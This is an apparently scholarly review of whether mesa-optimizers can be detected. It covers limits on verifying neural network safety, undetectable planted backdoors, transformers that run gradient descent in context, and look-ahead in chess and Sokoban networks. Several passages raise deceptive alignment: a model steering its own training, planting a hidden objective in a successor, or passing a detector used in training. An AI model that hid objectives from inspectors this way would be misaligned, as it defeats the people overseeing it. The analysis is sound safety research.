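For example, we can check the statement "program A doesn't halt within the time and memory available" for a particular computer and time limit by running A. But the statement holds for every finite computer and every time limit only if A never halts, and no general method can establish that. Trying larger and larger limits would eventually reveal a violation if there was one, but could never confirm that there wasn't.

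Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable for any one fixed finite system, though checking it may be intractable, but objects to Melo and colleagues that a general AI could turn itself into any of infinitely many other systems, so a useful guarantee would have to cover all of them. This argument assumes that the systems can be arbitrarily large. If the AI's memory is limited, the number of systems it could become is enormous but finite. The argument also doesn't apply to the question of whether one particular network is a mesa-optimizer, because that network is a fixed system.

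Another theorem in the same paper concerns self-modification, modeled as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. Under certain assumptions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it agrees with its successor on a safety property, meaning that both have the property or both lack it. The proof treats this agreement as a property of the original program and applies Rice's theorem to it.

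Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can determine whether a program already known to be safe will remain safe, and that only systems that have stopped changing can have lasting certificates. The paper's own example shows that this doesn't follow. The property in the example is answering every question, and the rule changes a program by removing its answers to all questions except question 0, so every program with the property immediately loses it. Anyone who knows that a program has the property can therefore predict, without any analysis, that the program will lose it. The undecidable question is whether the program had the property to begin with.

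The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose that the property is answering question 0, and that each successor responds to question n as its predecessor would have responded to question n + 1. A program that answers question 0 then keeps the property only if it also answers question 1, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it does. So some kinds of self-modification make certification impossible, but others don't. If a system can rewrite its network but not the filter on its outputs, those outputs remain acceptable however often it changes, provided that each new network halts. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, which seems right, but engineers can choose to accept them.

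### How hard a finite check can be

Trying every input may take 40,000 years even when it is possible in principle, so it matters whether there are faster methods. Most of the results concern ReLU networks, in which each neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. For all inputs that make the same set of neurons positive, the whole network is one linear formula, which is easy to analyse. A network with 20 ReLU neurons has at most about a million such sets, however many bits its input has, but the number can double with every extra neuron.

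In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. One such property is whether any input in a given range makes the output reach a certain value. It's easy to check a proposed input. But a method that could always quickly find one that works, or establish that none exists, would also quickly solve thousands of scheduling problems and logic puzzles for which nobody knows a fast general method. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) lists this result alongside several later ones.

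The proofs work by turning a logic puzzle into a network. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a clear construction. The puzzle has n variables, each true or false, and m clauses such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its first hidden layer computes which conditions hold, such as "b is false", its second computes which clauses are satisfied, and its output counts the satisfied clauses. Inputs between 0 and 1 don't help, because rounding them to 0 or 1 never lowers the count. So the output can reach m exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. A puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs only 1,201 neurons besides the inputs, but has 2^100 possible assignments.

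A safety check must instead determine whether every output is acceptable. One input that produces an unacceptable output proves that a network is unsafe, but no known method gives a short proof of safety for every safe network. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) shows that this problem is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for problems of this form. The proof converts a logical formula into a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is always true.

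For transformers, the difficulty depends mainly on how long the inputs can be. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) and *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) study whether a given transformer accepts at least one text.

| Kind of transformer | Length of input | Difficulty | Shown by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any computable kind that includes the basic one studied | At most n, where n is small enough to write out an input | NP-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |
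| Any computable kind that includes the basic one studied | At most n, where n may be a number with many digits | NEXPTIME-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Fixed number of bits per value | Unlimited | Decidable but NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Each attention step selects a single position | Unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Precision can grow with the input | Unlimited | Undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |

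For NEXPTIME-complete problems, even checking a proposed answer can take exponential time, and EXPSPACE-complete problems can require exponential memory. These results are less directly relevant to real language models, which accept only a limited amount of text. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove theirs by showing that small transformers can enforce a count up to 2^(2^n), so the shortest text they accept is at least that long, or about 10^308 symbols for n = 10. With a limit on text length, the problem is NP-complete, which is still hard. Bergsträßer and colleagues report substantial practical progress in verifying feed-forward networks but regard transformers as still largely out of reach.

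Loops, like long inputs, make verification harder. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) considers a ReLU network four neurons wide that runs repeatedly on its own output. As the limit on the number of steps is loosened, verification goes from NP-hard to NEXP-hard and finally to undecidable. The undecidable case requires numbers of unlimited precision, which serve as unlimited memory. An agent on a real computer has neither, but the result illustrates why a small model can be much harder to analyse in a long loop than in a single run.

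### Questions about structure may be harder

All of these results are about behaviour. Without a definition of a mesa-optimizer, nobody can say exactly how hard it is to detect one, but Wurm's analysis suggests what to expect. In an ordinary safety check, the inputs vary and the parameters are fixed, so each unknown is multiplied by a known number. If the parameters vary as well, unknowns are multiplied by each other, and verification becomes as hard as determining whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This is true even for networks whose neurons only pass on weighted sums, although these networks are easy to verify when the parameters are fixed.

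This matters for Flint's idea of retargetability, under which a small change can give a system a different target. A test based on this idea would have to determine whether some small change to the parameters makes the network pursue a new target, whatever the input. Wurm considers a question of the same form, whether engineers can repair a faulty network by changing its parameters, and places it at an even higher level of difficulty. That doesn't prove that testing for retargetability is as hard, since a suitable definition might have special structure that makes testing easier.

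Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, the part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that even basic versions of this search are infeasible in the worst case, including when an approximate answer would be enough. So full access to a network's internals doesn't by itself make its structure easy to find.

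### Worst cases and trained networks

NP-completeness describes how hard a problem is in its hardest cases. The proofs show that no fast method works for every network unless there are also fast methods for all the logic puzzles. They use networks deliberately built from those puzzles. There is no known reason why gradient descent would produce such networks, but there is also no proof that it doesn't.

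*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, no exact verifier is fast on average for every network when random noise of typical size 0.0005 is added to each parameter. This rules out the simplest version of the hope that hard cases depend on precise coincidences between parameters, which the randomness of training would destroy. Something like this does explain why the simplex method, a standard algorithm for planning problems, is fast in practice despite having terrible worst cases. The proof uses puzzles in which either some assignment satisfies all the clauses or every assignment violates at least a tenth of them, which leaves a wide gap between the highest outputs of the corresponding safe and unsafe networks. The noise almost never closes this gap. With 64 clauses, the smallest number in the proof, it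 changes the correct answer at most 0.03% of the time.

But an adversary chooses the network before the noise is added, and Soltanalian explicitly doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The result shows only that small random changes to the parameters don't make every network easy to verify.

NP-completeness and coNP-completeness concern the networks that are hardest to check for safety, and the check already covers every input. Yao argues that this worst case is nevertheless the right standard for advanced AI, because a misaligned system would look for edge cases, "effectively turning every deployment into a worst-case scenario". But looking for edge cases after deployment finds the worst inputs and doesn't make the network harder to check. To do that, the system would have to influence its own parameters, which a deceptively aligned model with some control over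 its training might conceivably do.

Yao also extends the theorem to checks with an error tolerance, but only if the tolerance is below the smallest possible nonzero error rate. With 100-bit inputs, all equally likely, a single bad input gives an error rate of about 10^−30, so a tolerance below that allows no bad inputs. For high-stakes systems, Yao asks for an error rate of at most one in a billion. By the 3/n limit, about three billion clean tests would support that.

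A verifier can also be useful without solving every case. Complexity theorems don't rule out one that proves some networks safe, finds faults in others, and gives no verdict on the rest. Its value would depend on how often it reaches a verdict on the networks people actually train, which has to be measured. Engineers can also choose architectures that are easier to analyse, as Melo and colleagues recommend.

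### Behaviour that someone has hidden

Wurm, discussing work by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, notes that under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can deliberately plant some behaviours in a network that cannot be found efficiently, even with full access to its weights. This limit differs in kind from coNP-completeness because it rules out efficient detection for the networks that such a developer produces, while a coNP-complete problem can still be easy for most networks.

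No efficient detector can therefore find every dangerous behaviour in every network. But the result relies on someone deliberately hiding the behaviour. Gradient descent normally changes parameters only to lower the loss, and making an objective hard to find doesn't lower it. So the result is no reason to expect that a mesa-objective that arises by accident would be hidden in this way. Such an objective could still be hard to find, because it could be spread across many layers or stored in a form that nobody has thought to look for.

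The line between accidental and deliberate concealment is not always clear. If engineers use a detector's verdict as part of the training signal, gradient descent will favour networks that the detector passes, including any with a bad objective in a form it misses. A capable model that helps to train its successor could also plant a hidden objective on purpose. An inspector therefore has reason to ask where a network came from as well as what is in it. A laboratory that trained a network itself, on data and code it controls, can largely rule out deliberate concealment by people, but someone who downloads the same weights from a stranger can't, even with the same tests.

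## Proofs that small transformers learn to optimize in context

The complexity theorems don't rule out finding an optimizer in a particular network, and researchers have found one in some small transformers. They were trying to explain in-context learning, in which a model gets better at a task by using examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. If a text lists a few countries with their capitals and ends with another country, a language model will usually supply the right capital. The forward pass must somehow pick up the rule from the examples. In *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues argue that, at least in the tasks they studied, it does so by gradient descent. The network fits a small model to its input, using the same kind of method that engineers used to train the network.

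### What an attention layer computes

A transformer represents each token of its input as a list of numbers, and an attention layer updates each list using the ones before it. From every token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the token by matrices of learned parameters. To update a token, the layer compares its query with the key of each token so far, by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. This gives each of those tokens a score. The layer then adds up the values, weighted by their scores:

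new token = old token + sum of (key · query) × value.

Standard transformers first put the scores through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and add up to 1. Most of the theory leaves this step out, and the result is called linear attention. Despite its name, linear attention isn't linear in its input, because the layer multiplies together keys, queries and values that all come from the input.

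### One layer, one gradient step

Suppose that a network reads a sequence of observations s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, where each is the previous one multiplied by the same unknown matrix W. To predict the next observation, one could look for a matrix Φ that would have predicted the sequence so far. The squared error of Φ on the observations up to s_t is

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s_{i+1} − Φs_i‖², summed over i from 1 to t − 1.

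One step of gradient descent from a starting guess Φ₀, with learning rate η, gives

Φ₁ = Φ₀ + η Σ (s_{i+1} − Φ₀s_i) s_iᵀ,

where s_iᵀ is s_i written as a row. The network doesn't need Φ₁ itself, only the prediction Φ₁s_t:

Φ₁s_t = Φ₀s_t + Σ (s_i · s_t) × η(s_{i+1} − Φ₀s_i).

This has the same form as the attention update. The old token holds the first prediction, Φ₀s_t. The key is an earlier observation s_i, the query is the current observation, and the value is η times the starting guess's error in predicting the observation after s_i. Proposition 1 of the paper gives parameter matrices that produce these keys, queries and values, assuming that each token already contains the first prediction, the current observation and the previous one. A layer with these parameters performs one gradient step for every position in the sequence at once.

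In one dimension, the observations are numbers. For example, in the sequence 2, 1, 0.5, each number after the first is half the one before, so the next is 0.25. We set Φ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1.

- By gradient descent, the starting guess predicts 0 each time, so its errors are 1 and 0.5. The step gives Φ₁ = 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.25, and the prediction is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.
- By attention, the keys are 2 and 1 and the query is 0.5, so the scores are 1 and 0.5. The values are 0.1 and 0.05. The weighted sum is 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125.

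The prediction is half of what it should be because the step was too short. With η = 0.2, Φ₁ would be 0.5. The sequence 4, 2, 1 follows the same rule, but with η = 0.2 it gives Φ₁ = 2 and a prediction of 2 instead of 0.5. The right learning rate is 1 divided by the sum of the squared inputs, which is 1/5 for the first sequence and 1/20 for the second. A single layer has one learning rate stored in its parameters and can't adjust it to each sequence.

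Several layers can do the division approximately. In Proposition 2, the early layers use the series 1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …, which works for h between 0 and 2. For h = 0.5, the running totals are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and they approach 2. Each extra layer improves the approximation, and one gradient step at the end gives nearly the best possible Φ (apart from a penalty on large entries). In more than one dimension, the layers approximate the inverse of a matrix instead. Changing the size or direction of a gradient step in this way is called preconditioning.

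### Comparing trained networks with the construction

The construction shows only that suitable parameters exist. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) tested whether training finds them. The researchers trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems, each with ten example pairs and a new random rule connecting inputs to outputs. The trained layer had the same loss as one step of gradient descent with a well-chosen learning rate, even on inputs from a different range. Its parameters also matched the construction after rescaling, which was needed because multiplying one pair of the layer's matrices by a number and dividing the other pair by the same number leaves every output unchanged. Averaging the trained parameters with the constructed ones did not change the loss.

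That training explicitly rewarded learning from examples. *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* instead trained networks only to predict the next observation, as language models are trained to predict the next token. Some sequences followed a linear rule like the one above, some revealed only part of an underlying state, and some followed a nonlinear rule. The researchers drew new random matrices for every sequence, so a network couldn't succeed by memorizing one rule.

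For a single linear layer, the result was again nearly exact. With six layers, von Oswald and colleagues could replace the 3,200 parameters in each attention head with 16 numbers, and the loss hardly changed. But they found the resulting formula "convoluted" and couldn't match it exactly to their construction, so they used probes instead. If each layer improves the prediction, a probe should recover the next observation more accurately from later layers, and it did. Probes for the preconditioned input that Proposition 2 predicts also became more accurate with depth.

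Standard transformers, with softmax and additional layers between the attention layers, allow a more demanding test. Each of their tokens contains only the current observation, but the theory requires pairs of consecutive observations, so it predicts that the first layer will learn to combine them. After training, a probe on the first layer's output at position 50 could recover observation 49 almost perfectly, but its error rose quickly for earlier observations. When the observations revealed only part of the state, one past observation wasn't enough to predict the next, so the theory predicts that the first layer will combine more of them. On these sequences, the probe could recover observations 46 to 49.

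A rival explanation is that the network looks for the past observation most similar to the current one and copies whatever came next. Such retrieval depends on softmax to pick out one item, so the researchers replaced individual softmax layers with linear ones trained to imitate them. When observations had enough dimensions, the linear replacements worked almost as well for every layer except the first, which is hard to explain if the later layers were retrieving single items. Retrieval also gets much worse as the number of dimensions grows, while least-squares fitting hardly does.

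Finally, they compared a three-layer and a seven-layer transformer with three and seven steps of the algorithm in Proposition 2. The error fell with sequence length in almost exactly the same way. The match is more convincing because they had tuned the algorithm's settings for its own best performance, not to imitate the transformers.

The most persuasive test, to my mind's eye of a sceptic, is one that the theory passes by predicting a mistake.

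The researchers took a transformer trained on sequences and gave it a regression problem as a list of inputs, each followed by its label. The network improved with more examples, although it had not been trained on such problems. But it had learned to pair every observation with the one before it, so it also treated each label as if it predicted the next, unrelated input. Its error rose at first and then fell, and an ordinary least-squares fit that includes these false pairs has a similar error curve. This is a small, harmless example of pseudo-alignment, because the network was still minimizing the objective that had worked well in training, although that objective was partly wrong for the new problem.

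The paper also introduces the mesa-layer, an attention layer that solves the least-squares problem exactly instead of approaching it step by step. The reasoning is that if ordinary layers approximate this solution, a mesa-layer should do their job better. One mesa-layer clearly beat one linear attention layer and slightly beat six. A two-layer network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer had the lowest error of the models tested. This is weaker evidence than the rest, because a layer that solves the task exactly would help regardless of what the ordinary layers were doing.

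### A theorem about training

These experiments show where training ended up in particular runs. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, proved that it must end up there, under the following assumptions:

- The network is a single layer of linear attention, and its tokens already contain the current and previous observations.
- Training is gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the exact average loss over all possible sequences.
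- At the start, all the parameters that affect the prediction are zero, except for two blocks. These are the identity matrix multiplied by a number a in one case and b in the other.
- Each observation is W times the previous one, with no noise. W is diagonal, and its diagonal entries are random complex numbers of absolute value 1, drawn anew for each sequence.
- The first observation satisfies a moment condition. If we multiply powers of up to four different coordinates, and one of them appears only to the first power, the product must average zero. Certain averages of fourth and sixth degree must also be finite and the same for every coordinate. Independent, identically distributed coordinates with mean zero and finite moments meet this condition, including normally distributed ones.

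The trained layer then predicts by taking one gradient step on the squared error, starting from Φ = 0. The moment condition makes this provable because it keeps the gradient of every other parameter at zero. Only a and b change, and they move as if they were descending the surface (c₂ − c₁ab)²/(2c₁), where c₁ and c₂ depend on the data. This surface has several flat places, but its lowest points are all those where ab = c₂/c₁. (The equations imply one exception: if a and b start out exactly opposite, both shrink to zero and the layer learns nothing.)

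Zheng and colleagues also proved two negative results. One is that the learned optimizer can make poor predictions. If the first observation is normally distributed and the training sequences are long, the layer's prediction is on average only a fifth of the true value, no matter how much context it has.

The one-dimensional case shows where the fifth comes from. Multiplying by W doesn't change the size of an observation, so every observation has the same size as the first, s₁. The gradient step then gives a prediction of cs₁² times the true value, where c is the learned step size. The squared error is s₁²(1 − cs₁²)², and its average is smallest when c is the average of s₁⁴ divided by the average of s₁⁶. For a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ², that is 3σ⁴/15σ⁶, or 1/(5σ²). Since s₁² averages σ², the prediction is on average a fifth of the true value. Sequences with large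 values produce most of the squared error, so training settles on a step size that suits them but is much too small for typical sequences. If s₁ always has the same size, one step size works for every sequence and the predictions are correct.

Someone who saw only these shrunken predictions might not guess that the layer was minimizing squared error. The layer has the right objective but optimizes it imperfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners and reward functions concerns the same ambiguity between a different objective and imperfect optimization.

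The other negative result concerns sequences whose first observation is always a vector of ones, which violates the moment condition. Zheng and colleagues proved that training then doesn't lead to plain gradient descent unless the off-diagonal parameters are held fixed. In simulations, the two blocks filled with nonzero entries, which looks like some form of preconditioned gradient descent. When the researchers started from random parameters, which the theorem doesn't cover, and used normally distributed first observations, the blocks still became diagonal, but with different step sizes for different coordinates.

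Preconditioning seems to be common. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and colleagues showed that the best single layer performs one preconditioned step, and that stacked layers can perform one step each. *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (2025) proves that, for another kind of data, a linear transformer's forward pass is equivalent to optimizing two groups of objectives at once. Small changes to the data can therefore change which algorithm and objective an investigator should look for.

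### Do language models do this?

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) object that a transformer's ability to simulate gradient descent doesn't mean that real language models do so. They tested LLaMa-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, on four text classification tasks. They either put up to eight labelled examples in the model's input, or fine-tuned it on the same examples with gradient descent and then tested it without them.

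In-context learning and fine-tuning gave different results. The ten words to which the model gave the highest probability overlapped less between the two methods than between two prompts with the same examples in a different order. On a news classification task, fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy. It took 512 examples to reach 69%, which was comparable to in-context learning with a few examples. In-context learning was also more sensitive to the order of the examples than variants of gradient descent that process them one at a time. Order has no effect on plain gradient descent, because it averages over all examples.

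This is good evidence against the claim that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning the model on the examples. It is weaker evidence against the kind of optimizer that von Oswald and colleagues found, which adjusts a small temporary model in the activations. Shen and colleagues tried to account for such an optimizer by fine-tuning only one layer's value matrix, but they acknowledge that they couldn't search every possible sub-model. Order can also matter to an in-context optimizer with several layers, because each token is updated using only the tokens before it.

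They also point out that the constructed key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros in a model of LLaMa's size, whereas LLaMa's actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero. But sparsity depends on the coordinates in which a network stores its information, and rotating those coordinates could leave the same construction with hardly any zeros.

*Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) later extended the constructions to a more realistic setting, replacing regression with classification and linear attention with softmax. It showed that one softmax layer can perform a step of kernel gradient descent, which fits a curved rule by measuring how close examples are to each other. The step size adapts to the context, shrinking when many examples lie near the new input. In the paper's experiments, single-layer networks trained on artificial data behaved much like this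 algorithm.

One could also describe their formula more simply, as a vote among neighbours that involves no optimization. The layer gives each labelled example a weight that falls with its distance from the new input, then adds up the weighted labels. Both descriptions fit the same arithmetic, much as a single gradient step on (x − a)² can also be described as copying a.

In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) studied reinforcement learning instead of prediction. They constructed a linear attention layer that takes a record of states, actions and rewards and performs one update of SARSA, a standard algorithm for estimating how much reward each action will bring. They did the same for actor-critic methods, which adjust a policy along with such estimates. They also proved that training converges to the construction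 if it starts close enough and the training tasks are varied enough. However, the training loss was the distance between the layer's output and the correct SARSA update. The layer learned to copy an algorithm that Liang and Lai had chosen, so the result doesn't show that training for reward alone would produce such an algorithm.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of pretrained models. It tested 12 open-weight language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on sequences from hidden Markov models. Such a sequence depends on a state that the observer can't see, much as whether passers-by carry umbrellas depends on weather that someone indoors can't see. With enough context, the models' predictions generally approached the best possible ones, but no single known algorithm matched the models' predictions in all 75 settings. Three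 families of algorithms remained plausible. Two fit a linear rule to features of recent observations, which a transformer can do by gradient descent, and the third combines statistics about short runs of symbols.

Dai and colleagues proved that transformers can implement all three, so proving what is possible doesn't show which one a trained model uses. With probes and interventions, they found simple internal representations that affected the models' predictions and differed between kinds of sequence. Some of the information that probes could read in early layers had no effect on the output, because later computation bypassed it.

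They also trained a small transformer on sequences from a single hidden Markov model. It learned to apply a fixed rule to the last few observations, and its output parameters nearly matched the theoretical ones. Because it had only one system to learn, it could store the rule in its parameters instead of fitting it again for each sequence. Von Oswald and colleagues had changed the system with every sequence, which made that impossible. The contrast fits Hubinger and colleagues' argument that varied environments favour internal optimization, although the two experiments also differ in other ways.

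Engineers can also build the optimizer into the model. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) trained language models with up to a billion parameters, using improved mesa-layers as the attention layers. Each layer runs a standard equation solver for a number of steps that can vary with the text. The models predicted text better than several rival designs, including transformers of the same general build, though transformers remained better at recalling details from their input. Despite the name, these models are optimizers by design, like TreeQN, and could serve as controls for detection methods at a more realistic scale.

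### Detection with the answer in hand

For single linear layers, researchers achieved detection by identifying an algorithm and its objective inside trained networks and checking both against the parameters as well as the outputs. They could do this because they had guessed the algorithm and objective in advance. They chose tasks for which least squares is a good solution, wrote down parameters that implement it, and worked out which differences between two sets of parameters don't matter. Then they only had to compare the trained parameters with the ones they had written down.

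Matching outputs would have been less convincing, because any algorithm that solves these tasks well gives similar predictions. Guessing the wrong algorithm could also have produced a false negative. For example, comparing Zheng and colleagues' network for the vector of ones with plain gradient descent would have shown a mismatch, even if the network was running a preconditioned version. The method was already inconclusive for the six-layer network. Its heads could be summarized in 16 numbers each, but the researchers still couldn't say exactly which algorithm those numbers described. Nobody has a construction to compare with for an unknown mesa-objective in a large language model.

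It is also debatable whether a single gradient step counts as a search. This layer never computes the loss L(Φ) or even the matrix Φ₁, so the objective appears only in the mathematician's description of the layer. The deeper networks come closer to search because they improve a prediction over several layers, but they don't obviously compare alternatives either.

### Why fitting a regression is not pursuing a goal

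Even if we count these networks as mesa-optimizers, they only adjust Φ, a temporary set of numbers inside the forward pass, to minimize its error L(Φ) on observations they have already received. Those data are fixed, so the network can lower the error only by changing Φ. L(Φ) doesn't depend on anything that happens after the prediction. It therefore gives the network no reason to influence later data, just as fitting a line to last week's temperatures gives a forecaster no reason to make next week's weather easier to predict.

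Deceptive alignment requires much more than in-context optimization. Hubinger and colleagues' conditions include an objective that extends across parameter updates and a model that represents that it is being selected. The in-context objective is replaced with each new sequence and contains no information about training. It also doesn't conflict with the base objective in the training setting, since a better fit to past observations usually improves prediction of the next one.

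The results answer one objection to the safety argument, that gradient descent could never find an optimization algorithm through small improvements. It can find a simple one, and Zheng and colleagues prove that it does under their assumptions. The results provide little evidence about how often training produces a network that chooses actions by searching through their consequences, as a chess player does, and none about whether such a network would have the wrong objective.

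Liang and Lai's layer is somewhat closer to the worrying case, because its updates improve a policy for gaining reward. But the rewards are part of its input, so whoever supplies them sets the objective. The kind of mesa-optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues feared would have its own objective in its parameters and would optimize for it regardless of the rewards in its input.

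## Planning found inside chess and Sokoban networks

Researchers have looked for planning inside game-playing networks because playing a game, unlike fitting a regression, involves choosing between actions. A network plans when it works out where its possible moves would lead before it makes one. Researchers found strong signs of planning in a chess network and much of the planning procedure in a small network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, although engineers had not built a planner into either network.

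### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. In a single forward pass, the network gives a probability to every legal move, and playing this way it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer with 109 million parameters that treats the 64 squares of the board much as a language model treats tokens, so every square has its own activations in every layer. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would store information about a future move in the activations of the square where the piece lands.

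Simple rules of thumb are enough for many chess positions, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where such rules probably fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move, and discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve. They also discarded those that Leela itself got wrong, because they had no reason to expect the network to represent a winning line it hadn't found. That left 22,500 puzzles. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third.

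Three kinds of evidence suggest that Leela takes the third move into account when it chooses the first. One comes from activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a network into another. The researchers made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position, but with one square's activations copied from the changed position. In the tenth layer, copying the activations of the third move's landing square reduced the correct move's log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the first move's landing square and the square they had changed, averaged a reduction of 0.55, which would lower 50% to 37%.

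Attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, provide further evidence. One head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Zeroing only the weight for this pair had a much larger effect than zeroing all the others, and it reduced the log odds by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of a particular type of piece, such as rooks. When the researchers stopped the heads for the piece making the third move (a rook, knight or bishop) from carrying information out of its landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. The network apparently uses these heads to compute what the piece could do from its new square.

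Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square, given the first move's. After the twelfth layer it was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random parameters, so most of the accuracy must have come from Leela's training rather than the probe's.

The 92% applies only to the selected puzzles, in which Leela finds the single best line. Selecting puzzles this way is reasonable for showing that a network sometimes looks ahead, but not for measuring how often. The selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, and the effects were weaker when it landed elsewhere.

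*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to longer lines. Probes could still predict the fifth move's landing square and, with low accuracy, the seventh's. The mechanism depended strongly on the position. The head in the twelfth layer mattered most when the opponent immediately captured the piece that had just moved, especially if the line ended in checkmate. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head mattered much. The twelfth-layer head also carried information back from the fifth move when the captures followed a similar pattern later in the line, so it seems to respond to a type of position rather than to a fixed number of moves ahead.

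### Why look-ahead is not yet search

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the plan with the highest value. Under this definition, a network that follows a single line of moves to its end looks ahead but doesn't search. Jenner and colleagues say they didn't test whether Leela compares lines.

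Cruz used 609 positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. So the later moves of both lines affect the choice, as they would if the network compared the two lines.

But they could also have this effect without any comparison of outcomes. Suppose one part of the network recognizes a mating pattern that begins with a knight sacrifice, and another part recognizes one that begins with a queen check. Each part makes its pattern's first move more likely. Since the probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, damaging either part makes the other part's move more likely. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't determine whether Leela plans or does sophisticated pattern matching.

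Leela's training also limits what one can conclude. This version learned by imitating the results of tree searches run by an earlier version, so training directly rewarded agreement with a search algorithm. Look-ahead is a natural way to match search results, and it might be less likely to develop in a network trained only to win. Neither study identified where Leela scores the positions it looks ahead to, so the two studies provide little evidence about a mesa-objective.

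### Sokoban and the network that learned it

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible. Researchers use levels with four boxes and four targets in an 8 by 8 playing area. The reward is +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level, and −0.1 for every step. Finishing in 30 steps without pushing a box off a target earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11.

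Arthur Guez and colleagues designed the network in 2019, and Taufeeque and colleagues trained and released a version of it. It has 1.29 million parameters and three layers. Each layer contains 32 channels, which are grids of numbers with one number for each square of the level. A layer updates each number using the numbers at nearby squares, with the same weights everywhere in the level. Before every step, the network runs its three layers three times, and keeps its activations for the next step.

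The network was trained with model-free reinforcement learning, which means it was not given a simulator of the game or a planning procedure. After two billion steps on 900,000 levels, the network solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a harder set.

The network's behaviour suggests planning. When the researchers showed it the starting position for six extra steps before letting it move, its success rate on the harder set rose by 4.7%. Without this extra time, the network often walks in a circle before touching a box, although each step lowers its reward by 0.1. The circles apparently give it time to compute. Six extra steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles, and when Taufeeque and colleagues trained new versions with a "do nothing" action that carried only a small penalty, those versions stood still more often and circled less.

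*Pacing outside the box*, a 2024 post from the research organisation FAR AI, presented the network as a mesa-optimizer because of this behaviour. A reader asked how anyone knew the network used the extra time to search. It might instead be extracting more complicated features from the same position, as a deeper network would. Distinguishing between these explanations required examining the network's internal computations.

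### What the probes could and couldn't show

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained their own version of the network, then trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can also be "never". They took the correct answers from what the agent went on to do.

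Probes that read the activations for a single square did far better than probes that read the raw board. Plotted on the board, their predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the agent had time to compute before its first move. They seemed to grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, and sometimes a longer route that worked replaced an impossible one. These replacements are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, and that evidence comes from looking at examples.

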